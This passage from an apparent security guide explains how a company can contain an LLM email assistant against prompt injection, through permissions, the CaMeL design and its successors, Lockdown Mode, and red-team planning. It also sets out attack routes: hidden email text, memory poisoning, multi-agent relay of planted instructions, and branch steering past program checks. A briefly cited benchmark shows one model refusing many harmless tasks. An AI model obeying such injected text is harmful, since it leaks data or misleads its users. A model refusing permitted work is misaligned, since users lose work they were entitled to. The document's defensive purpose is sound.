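A "never" claim also has to use terms that ordinary software can check. "The assistant never sends sensitive information to outsiders" does not qualify. Software cannot reliably recognise sensitive information, and the assistant's job includes sending outsiders some of what it finds in the files. The company could make narrower claims instead:

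- The assistant never opens files in the personnel or contracts folders.
- The assistant never sends an email outside the company unless an employee has approved that exact email.
- The assistant never permanently deletes a message.

Software can check a folder name, an approval record or a delete command without understanding any text. But the narrower claims leave gaps. For example, an employee might approve an email without noticing that it contains a confidential price. The company should list this as a separate "rare" claim, so that nobody assumes the approval rule covers it.

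Each worst case needs its own claim. For example, a rule that requires the assistant to get approval only for external emails can prevent leaks outside the company but still leave it open to fraud. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use an internal email to ask a colleague to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

### Harms that no access rule can prevent

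An attacker can sometimes cause harm using only the access that the system needs for its task. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that a researcher used text hidden in an email to manipulate Gmail's AI-generated summaries. Google responded that it had updated its models to identify such attempts and block phishing links. No access rule could have prevented a misleading summary, because the attack only requires the system to read the email and show text to the user, which any summariser must do.

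To judge how serious this is, the company can ask what the attacker could do without the AI. A fraudster can already write an ordinary email saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this comparison for a tool that ranks CVs. If a CV can affect only its own score, an applicant who manipulates the tool gains no more than one who submits an especially good CV. Similarly, an attacker whose email distorts only its own summary gains little over one who simply lies in the email, although an employee may trust the assistant more than they would trust a stranger.

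An email that distorts the summaries of other people's messages is more dangerous. It could make the assistant report that a supplier has withdrawn a safety warning. The company can turn part of this problem into a "never" claim by having the model process each email separately, so that one message cannot affect the summary of another. The company can still make only a "rare" claim about whether each summary is faithful to its own email.

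Drafts pose a similar problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even if an assistant commits to its actions before it reads any email, an incoming message can still change what it writes in a reply. An employee who reviews the draft carefully could still miss confidential information hidden in it.

When software cannot check the text, the company can limit what depends on it. Suppose the accounts software blocks any change to a supplier's bank details until a second employee has phoned a number already on file and recorded the supplier's confirmation. The company can then tolerate an occasional false summary, because the summary alone cannot redirect a payment.

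### Choosing not to use a language model

For some tasks, any boundary strong enough to prevent the worst case would also prevent the task. The company can then choose not to use a language model. Microsoft advises teams to rethink a feature that they cannot defend without unacceptable harm, rather than accept the risk by default. Waiting for the technology to improve is not a dependable alternative. Gavish (2026), writing for a company that sells an AI email assistant, says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

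This option is cheapest before anyone builds the system. ETSI requires organisations deciding whether to create an AI system to document the problem they want to solve, the security risks and how they would reduce them. An NCSC article republished by New Business suggests asking whether the task needs AI, or whether the organisation could simplify it, drop it or automate it more safely. Many of the parts company's customers only want to know where an order is. A web page where they enter an order number would tell them without passing any text to a model.

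A company may need to decide, for example, whether its assistant should process suppliers' requests to change their bank details. In the worst case, the company sends a large payment to a fraudster and may never recover it. Software cannot tell from an email whether the request is genuine, so a rule that blocked every fraudulent request would block the genuine ones too.

The company also cannot rely on successful attacks being rare, because emails cost almost nothing to send and an attacker can keep trying. It should instead use a form behind a login, followed by a phone call, which does the same job without a model.

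Drafting replies to customers is a better use. The company can block the model's access to the most damaging files and require approval before anything is sent, and the model still saves employees time. Summarising trade newsletters is safer still if the model doing it cannot access the inbox or the files.

The alternatives carry risks too. Employees fall for fraudulent emails, and web forms have bugs, so the company should compare the model with the process it would replace. That comparison should include how easily an attacker can repeat a successful attack. An attack that has worked against a model once will often work again, whereas an employee who discovers a fraud can warn everyone else.

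The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are stricter, saying organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this advice would rule out an assistant for almost any company inbox. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, so the agencies seem to expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks.

The company can also use a model but let it do less on its own. The NCSC advice reported by Infosecurity Magazine starts with assessing how much autonomy the system needs. If employees would read every reply anyway, the assistant may not need permission to send. According to the article republished by New Business, people remain accountable for deploying an agent and for the access they give it, and an organisation should assign these responsibilities before connecting the agent to real data. For the parts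 company, that means deciding who approves the assistant's access before it reads any email.

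## Containing the system with controls outside the model

The parts company has listed what its email assistant must never do, and it assumes that an attacker can choose whatever the model writes. It now needs containment, or controls outside the model that limit what the model can reach or do, and therefore how much harm an attack can cause. For example, a malicious email may lead the model to request the staff records, but the file server will deny the request if the assistant's account cannot open the personnel folder.

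A control outside the model has to check every request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this principle complete mediation, and Anderson required it of the reference monitor in 1972. The control can still fail if an administrator writes a policy that permits too much or a developer introduces a bug that lets some requests skip the check.

### Permissions, sandboxes, network limits and approvals

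Least privilege, a principle from the 1970s, means giving each person or program only the permissions its job requires. It is usually the cheapest form of containment, and it guarantees that no email can make the assistant use a permission its account lacks. The company should therefore create a separate account for the assistant instead of lending it an employee's, which carries every permission that employee has collected over the years.

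Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes agents that cannot read sensitive data themselves but can approve someone else's access to it. The parts company's assistant might have no access to the contracts folder but still be able to answer the automatic emails that ask an employee to confirm a new user of that folder. A single permission can also be too broad. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential does not establish which specific actions an agent is authorised to take. Permission to send email lets the assistant send a fraudulent invoice as well as a delivery date, so the company also needs rules about individual emails.

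A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can reach only the files and connections placed there. Suppose the assistant writes short programs to add up figures in suppliers' spreadsheets. If a malicious spreadsheet leads it to write a destructive program, the program can destroy only what is in the sandbox, unless the sandbox fails, as some real ones have. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a sandbox for an agent that analyses company databases, and judge that it would not make the agent less useful. But an attacker could still explore the sandbox and get data out through the results of the analysis, which have to leave the sandbox to be of any use.

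Limits on outgoing network traffic restrict where a system can send data. They usually take the form of an allowlist, which blocks connections to any destination not on the list. The limit should be enforced in the network rather than by forbidding individual features, because a system can send data out in so many ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls these ways "almost limitless" and gives examples such as loading an image or offering the user a link to click. An allowlist guarantees that data cannot go directly to an unlisted site, but data can still reach a listed site where the attacker can read it, such as a public forum.

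Human approval holds an action until a person confirms it, but it guarantees only that somebody clicked a button. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that checking an email is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant, and that people who do not program cannot judge a stream of computer commands. High volume also makes careful review harder. If the parts company's assistant drafted 800 replies a day and an employee spent 15 seconds on each, approval would take more than three hours, and few people would read the last hundred as carefully as the first. Approval is more useful when ordinary software has already blocked most of what could go wrong, leaving the employee only a few decisions.

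### Rules for combining capabilities

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to deliver instructions and the external communication to receive the private data, so removing any one capability prevents the theft. An email assistant normally has all three.

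Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, and reports that suppliers fixed almost all the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. No supplier can do this for a user who connects tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool makes the theft possible. One connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code and publish changes that revealed it.

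The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it does not cover an assistant that deletes a safety complaint. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check.

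Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, which would defeat the purpose of an assistant that answers customers. It could work without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment. Or it could send emails only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the third option is practical for the parts company, and the check should cover internal emails too, because an attacker can use those for fraud.

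An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to them. The loss has to be permanent because any malicious text from the web remains in the model's input.

The protection this rule gives depends heavily on what a company counts as sensitive. An agent that reads strangers' emails and updates the public website handles no private data, so a company that read the rule carelessly would allow it. An attacker could then make it publish a false safety notice. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, aimed at the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it does not deal with lesser ones such as misinformation in an agent's answer.

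A stricter rule limits the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While the assistant handles a customer's email, it can look up only that customer's orders. If it reads emails from two customers together, it can do only what both of them are allowed to do. This is the usual fix for a confused deputy, applied to the author of the text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

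The rule needs a reliable way to establish who wrote the text, and an email's "from" line is not reliable. The rule also blocks some legitimate work. Because a stranger is not allowed to search the company's files, an assistant reading a stranger's email cannot search them either, even when they contain the answer to an ordinary question.

### Six designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

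A system can recover some of that usefulness by having one part read untrusted text and a different part decide what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, most of which use this separation.

| Design | How it works | What injected content can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the choice of action |
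| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted content | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the content, and the planning model handles the results without seeing them | Falsify a result that later goes into a tool call |
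| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any of the content is read | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, since the design guards against the user's prompt |

The action selector is the safest and the least capable. It would suit customers who want an order status or a copy of an invoice, but it gives up most of what a language model is good at. Map-reduce suits sorting files. To find this month's invoices, the company could have a separate model read each file and answer yes or no. A malicious file could then at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, and a forged invoice could do that anyway.

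Plan-then-execute protects less than it appears to when the planned tools are powerful. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant has fixed its plan as two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Injected text can still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive without adding a command to the plan.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to stay nearly as useful if it plans first, since a stranger's email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. This becomes difficult with one of their sample requests, in which a user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information its sender wants. The sender's text then determines what the assistant looks for, as the user requested.

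### How CaMeL checks each action

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced a design that uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, such as "summary 1", and never receives their text. An instruction in an email to delete everything therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

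*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a flaw in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model will then carry out the plan the user wanted, but with the wrong address, and send the document to the attacker without having seen anything suspicious.

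Researchers at Google DeepMind built CaMeL to close this hole. Before any untrusted content is opened, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program in a restricted version of Python. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program line by line and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs information from an email, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which must return its answer in a specified form, such as a date or an email address.

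The interpreter attaches tags, which CaMeL calls capabilities, to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds: one records where the value came from, and the other records who may read it. When the program computes a new value from old ones, the interpreter keeps track of that dependence, so an address extracted from an untrusted email stays untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

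Suppose the parts company adopts this policy: the assistant may send an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source and the recipient may read everything in the message. An employee then writes, "Email Priya in the warehouse the delivery date from our steel supplier's latest message." The privileged model writes a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the supplier's latest message.
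2. Have the quarantined model extract the delivery date.
3. Look up Priya's address in the company directory.
4. Send the date to that address.

At the fourth step, the interpreter checks the tags. The address came from the directory, which the company trusts. The date came from the supplier's message, which any employee in purchasing or the warehouse may read. Both conditions hold, so the email goes out.

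Next the employee writes, "Send the drawing for the new bracket to the contact named in the supplier's latest message." This time the quarantined model must extract an address. Hidden text in the message leads it to return the attacker's address, which passes for a normal result because it has the right form. But the interpreter has tagged the address as coming from an incoming email, so the policy denies the call to send the drawing.

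The policy would have blocked a genuine address too, because it checks where the address came from and not whether it is correct. The employee could type the address into the request, which would make it trusted, or the company could let employees approve such cases one by one. If the hidden text had told the assistant to forward the staff records, no policy would have been needed to stop it, because the program has no step that opens them.

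*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this last protection control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows, but it cannot add a new one. The policies deal with the remaining danger, which is that an attacker could supply bad values to a legitimate program.

### Gaps in CaMeL and its 2026 successors

The guarantee holds only where the interpreter's tracking works. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found places where it fails. CaMeL tags a value when secret data causes the program to change it, but not when secret data causes the program to leave it unchanged. A program could send an email whenever such a value stayed the same, and the recipient would learn something about a secret that no tag had recorded. The tracking also doesn't cover the process that reruns failed programs,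 so each failure can reveal a little more. These gaps are harder to exploit than a missing policy, because the privileged model never reads an outsider's text and so an outsider cannot write the program. But they mean that nobody should treat the original interpreter as proven.

Garby and colleagues built a replacement, Randori, on a small programming language whose tracking they proved correct with a computer proof checker. Because strict tracking makes some tasks impossible, the model that writes the program can declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on simulated banking tasks. Both involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file, so when the agent did what the user asked, it made the attacker's payment.

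CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent and does not extend to a group of agents that each use it. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three such agents, one to query a database, one to send messages and one to coordinate the other two. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The database contained a malicious instruction, which neither the database agent nor the coordinator acted on. But the coordinator included the instruction with the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

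Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on five models, with 949 attacked tasks for each. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tasks with no protection, in 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a benchmark and were not adapted to the defense, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the argument from multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence for it than these results.

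CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, as the program runs. Its successor, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs, which lets a company set rules about order and completion. In one example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security assistant must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program reached the disconnection step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT rejects the program at the start and gives the model the sequence of steps that would break the rule, so that the model can write a better program. Because the method simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

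The design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model wrote a program with branches for everything it expected might appear. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also lost part of CaMeL's protection. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click's position on the screen doesn't show whether it will log in or delete a file.

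### What CaMeL costs

The main drawback of these controls is that the agent completes fewer tasks. The table shows results from Peters-Gill and colleagues on the 97 harmless tasks of AgentDojo, which they adapted for groups of agents. The five unprotected models averaged 71.0% on the original benchmark and 71.7% on the adapted one, so the change made little difference to the difficulty. Claude Fable 5 refused many of the tasks, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack, so the table also gives its results for the 45 tasks left after excluding refusals.

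| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, all tasks | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, without refusals | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Newer models lose much less than older ones, presumably because they are better at writing a program for data they have not seen. But the losses were uneven on a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, where GPT-5.5 lost about 5 percentage points with separate CaMeL agents and Fable 5 lost about 21. Most failures came from committing to a program too early. An unprotected agent can run another search when it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches that the privileged model anticipated. In some runs, an agent could not find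 data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the program continued without adjusting for the substitution.

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the policies, so these figures show only the effect of planning first, without the check that stopped the drawing from going to the attacker. Garby and colleagues measured the effect of the policies by running each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without and 18 with. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise percentages, but completed runs fell by nearly half with both models, which is hard to attribute to chance.

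Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what it would take to stop them. In 97, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so planning first was generally enough. Policies matter for the other 47. A company whose worst cases all require actions outside the user's task might reasonably adopt CaMeL's planning step without its more demanding policies, provided it has checked that its list of worst cases is complete.

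A run over the whole AgentDojo benchmark showed a similar trade-off between security and completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares the defence it is named after with CaMeL's released code, adapted to AgentDojo. With CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. With SecureClaw, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as it works, the agent completed 59 and few attacks succeeded. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison, and adapting CaMeL's code may have caused it to fail some tasks, so 29 is probably nearer the low end of what a careful installation would achieve.

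CaMeL also takes more computing, because the privileged model has to write a program for each request and the quarantined model has to run separately for each piece of text the program needs interpreted. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only adjust the prompt or filter the input. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the quarantined model has the easier task, so using a small model for it can save some computing. If that model runs on the user's own machine, the supplier of the larger model never sees the emails.

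Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. The parts company must decide which addresses count as trusted, who may read each kind of document, and what happens when a supplier changes its staff. It must also document the exact form of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program without seeing any of that output. The documentation is mostly done once, but the policies need attention for as long as the assistant runs. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden, and Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits he finds such policies hard to think through. A company with no security staff would probably do better with a simpler assistant than with one whose policies nobody maintains.

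### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has taken a blunter approach in ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the ways data could leave (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It turns off or limits live web access, images in responses, file downloads, live connections to other services, and the modes for long research and for acting on websites. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

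An attacker who misleads a model while it browses the web could make it request a web address containing stolen data, which the attacker's site would record. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This protection does not rely on the model recognising the attack. Turning off images in responses should also close the kind of route that EchoLeak used in Microsoft's Copilot, where displaying an answer was enough to send data out.

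Lockdown Mode does not prevent prompt injection. A stored page can contain malicious text just as a live one can, and that text may still distort ChatGPT's answer. In terms of the lethal trifecta, the setting restricts external communication but leaves the private data and untrusted content in place. It is a sensible choice for someone who mainly fears a leak, but offers much less to someone who will base an important decision on the answer.

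An organisation's administrators can still allow specific apps, and specific actions within them, because some work depends on them. Each exception may give stolen data a way out again. If the parts company let ChatGPT post to a workspace it shares with a supplier, for example, stolen data could leave through that workspace. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users and aims it at people such as executives and security teams, which suggests that the mode makes ChatGPT considerably less useful.

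### What a contained system can still get wrong

A contained assistant can still produce false text. In the permitted example, hidden text in the supplier's message could have changed the delivery date. The wrong date would have passed every check and CaMeL would have sent it to Priya, because the tags record where a value came from but not whether it is true. The warehouse might then schedule a crew for the wrong day. The company can limit the damage by having the software attach the original message.

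The attacker can also steer a program along branches that its author meant for something else, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their tests, the program included a step for closing the cookie notices that most websites display. The agent clicked on an advertisement made to look like such a notice, which the program allowed, and the click opened the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried cross-checks, such as asking a second model whether it saw the same thing on the screen, but found attacks that got past these checks.

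Some requests let an attacker control an agent without breaking any defense. Garby and colleagues saw this happen when CaMeL, with its policies off, was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction the file might contain, using any tool. Whoever controlled the file therefore controlled the agent, even though CaMeL had kept the two models apart as designed. Employees often make requests like this ("do what she asks in her email"), and the company should ask them for specifics when they do.

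Debenedetti and colleagues warn that approvals can fail through user fatigue, in which people who face constant requests for permission begin to agree to all of them. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. If the parts company's policies send many legitimate emails to an employee for approval, the employee will learn that blocked emails are nearly always fine, and the attacker's email will arrive in the same queue. The company can keep the queue short by adding regular contacts to the trusted directory, after someone has verified each one, so that approval requests are rare enough that the employee reads them.

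## Planning a red-team exercise

The parts company now has a contained email assistant and a list of things the assistant must never do. The company wants people to attack the assistant before it answers real customers. What they find will depend heavily on choices the company makes beforehand, such as which parts of the system they may attack, how long they have and what counts as success.

Microsoft's red team describes each attack using a standard scheme, which Bullwinkel and colleagues divide into five parts. The table shows these parts for two of their examples.

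| Part | Email assistant | Video-processing product |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | An assistant that summarises a user's emails | An application that processes uploaded videos |
| Actor the team imitates | A scammer | A malicious user |
| Techniques | Prompt injection through an incoming email | A scan of the product's services, then a malicious video file |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell instructions from data | An outdated media component |
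| Impact | The user follows a malicious link | The attacker reaches internal resources |

Microsoft's team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who accidentally cause a failure, so the parts company should include among its actors an employee who gives the assistant a careless instruction.

### The whole system or the model alone

Testing the model alone takes less work, because testers can send it thousands of prompts without building an inbox or a file store. The results have some use for every product that contains the model, and they also show which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may fail to decode an instruction that a larger one would follow, so testing the small model with encoded attacks would probably waste time.

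Testing only the model cannot find flaws elsewhere in the system. In one video-processing product, an outdated component let an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems, and no prompt would have revealed it. The product team's update fixed that flaw, and isolating the component from the network limits the harm from any flaw found in it later.

A model-only test can also miss how the instructions and tools around a model change the effect of an attack. For its 2025 *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, Microsoft tested an email assistant with a memory where it could store and look up facts. A malicious email planted an instruction in the memory. When later emails asked about the company's code, the assistant forwarded internal information to an outsider in 4 of 10 cases. In the other six, it had not checked its memory. The testers then told the assistant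 to check its memory before every reply, as a developer might do to improve its answers, and the attack worked more than 80% of the time.

Both tests used the same model. Ten emails are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the testers knew why the first six attacks had failed, which makes the increase believable. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally, so its users might not have noticed anything wrong.

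People testing an agent need to watch its actions as well as its text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool. Such an agent would pass a test that looked only for harmful text.

Majumdar and colleagues would widen the scope much further. They argue that a team that attacks a finished product arrives after people have made many of the most important decisions. In their view, red-teaming should begin when somebody first proposes the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. A team that first sees the system a week before launch is poorly placed to argue against building it. They would continue red-teaming through design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement, when old backups may still contain private data.

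Microsoft's practice answers part of this criticism. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, only 24% of the products Microsoft's team tested were models. The rest were apps and features (45%), plugins (16%) and copilots (15%). The broader proposal is harder to carry out. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would require difficult coordination across an organisation and tools that do not yet exist, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI. A small company can get much of the benefit by asking the early questions itself and then giving the red team a complete system to attack. The parts company asked such questions when it moved changes of bank details to a form.

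### What the attackers may know and control

Researchers make very different assumptions about attackers. Of the 104 papers surveyed in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), some let the attacker only send prompts, while others allow tampering with training data or running costly searches. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests first choosing an adversary, anywhere from a persistent criminal group to a well-funded state, and then matching the red team's skills, size, time and starting access to that adversary. The parts company mainly has to worry about fraudsters, and perhaps a competitor who wants to know its prices.

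Giving the testers the assistant's design documents on the first day leaves them more time for the attacks themselves, but the company won't learn how long it takes to discover the design. An outsider would start without that information, but it tends not to stay secret. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of attacks on deployed agents, reports that many of the most damaging attacks depended on first learning how the agent worked, often just by asking it.

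Planners must also decide what the testers may control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether testers act as insiders or outsiders, which tools they can reach and whether they may deceive staff. The parts company should let them send emails from both a stranger's address and a supplier's account. Criminals take over suppliers' mailboxes, and an email sent from one would look genuine to employees and pass a check against the company's trusted directory.

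The team also has to decide which techniques to try first. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not provide. Real attackers also seem to favor simple techniques. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a phishing detector, in which the attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

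Microsoft's finding comes from experience, not a controlled comparison, and simple attacks will naturally do well against products with few defences. The finding is a good reason to begin with simple techniques. Stopping there would be a mistake, because many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues studied resisted simple attacks but failed against adaptive ones.

### People, automated attackers and their instructions

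Most teams will want both human and automated attackers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as slow, costly and hard to repeat often. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT produces variations of a prompt, runs attacks and scores the responses. It can also repeat an attack many times to estimate how often it succeeds. Microsoft still relies on people to decide which risks matter, to design attacks that combine several weaknesses, and to recognise kinds of harm that nobody has listed.

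Even a fully automated attacker needs instructions from a person, and these affect what it finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from one line to several hundred words. They then rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name different risks in more or less detail, and gave the 45 versions to the same automated attacker. It produced 22,500 attacks on five openly available models.

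Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the five original sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The evidence about the choice of risk is better, because the researchers varied it deliberately. A typical change in the risk area the attacker was told to look for shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31).

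Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify that a system is free of harms its instructions did not cover. The study used no human testers and elicited harmful text rather than harmful actions, so its figures may not apply to an email assistant. The parts company can still protect itself by giving testers a specific goal for each worst case, then some time with no goal except to cause trouble. It should keep the instructions with the results so that readers know what the testers were looking for.

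### Staff, contractors or the public

Employees on a red team know the business and already have access, but may hesitate to recommend cancelling a colleague's launch. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but usually cannot make it happen. The 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues describes this problem and suggests combining the two groups. A mixed team also needs to report to somebody who can stop the launch and whose success does not depend on it.

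Some researchers want the public to take part in red-teaming. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that in-house teams know too much about what to expect, are not diverse enough, and use the developer's list of harms instead of one that users might write. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) adds that repeating a test with the same kind of team does not necessarily widen its coverage. For example, a team of programmers might never think of a harm that would be obvious to a customer with poor English.

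Kennedy and colleagues describe three public exercises held in late 2024. The US standards agency NIST ran a pilot open to any adult living in the country, and 457 people enrolled. They tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. For the second exercise, organisers chose testers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers to attack office software in person. In the third, in Singapore, testers looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. These exercises show that organisers can recruit a broad group of testers, but the paper does not compare the testers' findings with an in-house team's.

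Microsoft's team accepts part of the argument. It brings in outside experts for subjects such as medicine, and Bullwinkel and colleagues ask whether open initiatives could draw on people from more backgrounds. But members of the public rarely get much time or access. In the 2024 review, crowd workers and visitors to live events spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, which is too short to learn how a company's mail system works. However, public exercises can be made more structured. The one at the hacker conference DEF CON moved from open prompt-hacking in 2023 to a more procedural evaluation in 2024, according to Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2024).

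Public testing is most useful when the harm depends on who is using the system. The parts company's problem is narrower, and strangers should not read its inbox, so it would do better to hire contractors to attack a copy of the system. It can still ask a few customers and warehouse workers which mistakes would hurt them most, and add their answers to the testers' goals.

### The budget

The exercises in the 2026 review typically lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks, while two of the developers in the 2024 review red-teamed for six or seven months before release. None of the 2024 case studies gave the full cost of the red-teaming, so a company planning its first exercise has little to compare its budget with.

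Limited time also affects what testers attempt. In one of those cases, crowd workers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The parts company can avoid this by setting aside time for each worst case. Otherwise, testers might spend the whole fortnight distorting summaries and never try to reach the contracts folder.

The budget also has to cover repeated runs of each test. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) warn in *AVISE* that one run is not enough. If an attack works one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will probably discard it, but one who tries it 20 times has about a one in eight chance of seeing it fail every time.

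### What counts as success and who judges it

For a "never" claim, the company can define a successful attack as an event that ordinary software detects. It could put fake records with unique codes in the contracts folder and have the mail server search outgoing messages for those codes. It should also check the assistant's file requests, since an attacker might get the records out in a different form.

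Claims that a failure is "rare" usually need a judge. Ordinary software cannot tell whether a summary is misleading, and a person cannot read thousands of them, so many teams use a language model. Lempinen and colleagues built one that was right 92% of the time about whether an attack had worked. If only 2 of 100 attacks succeed, a judge with that accuracy would get about eight verdicts wrong, and false alarms could easily outnumber real successes. An employee should therefore check every success the judge reports and a sample of the failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues find model judges adequate for simple questions, such as whether a response contains hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields.

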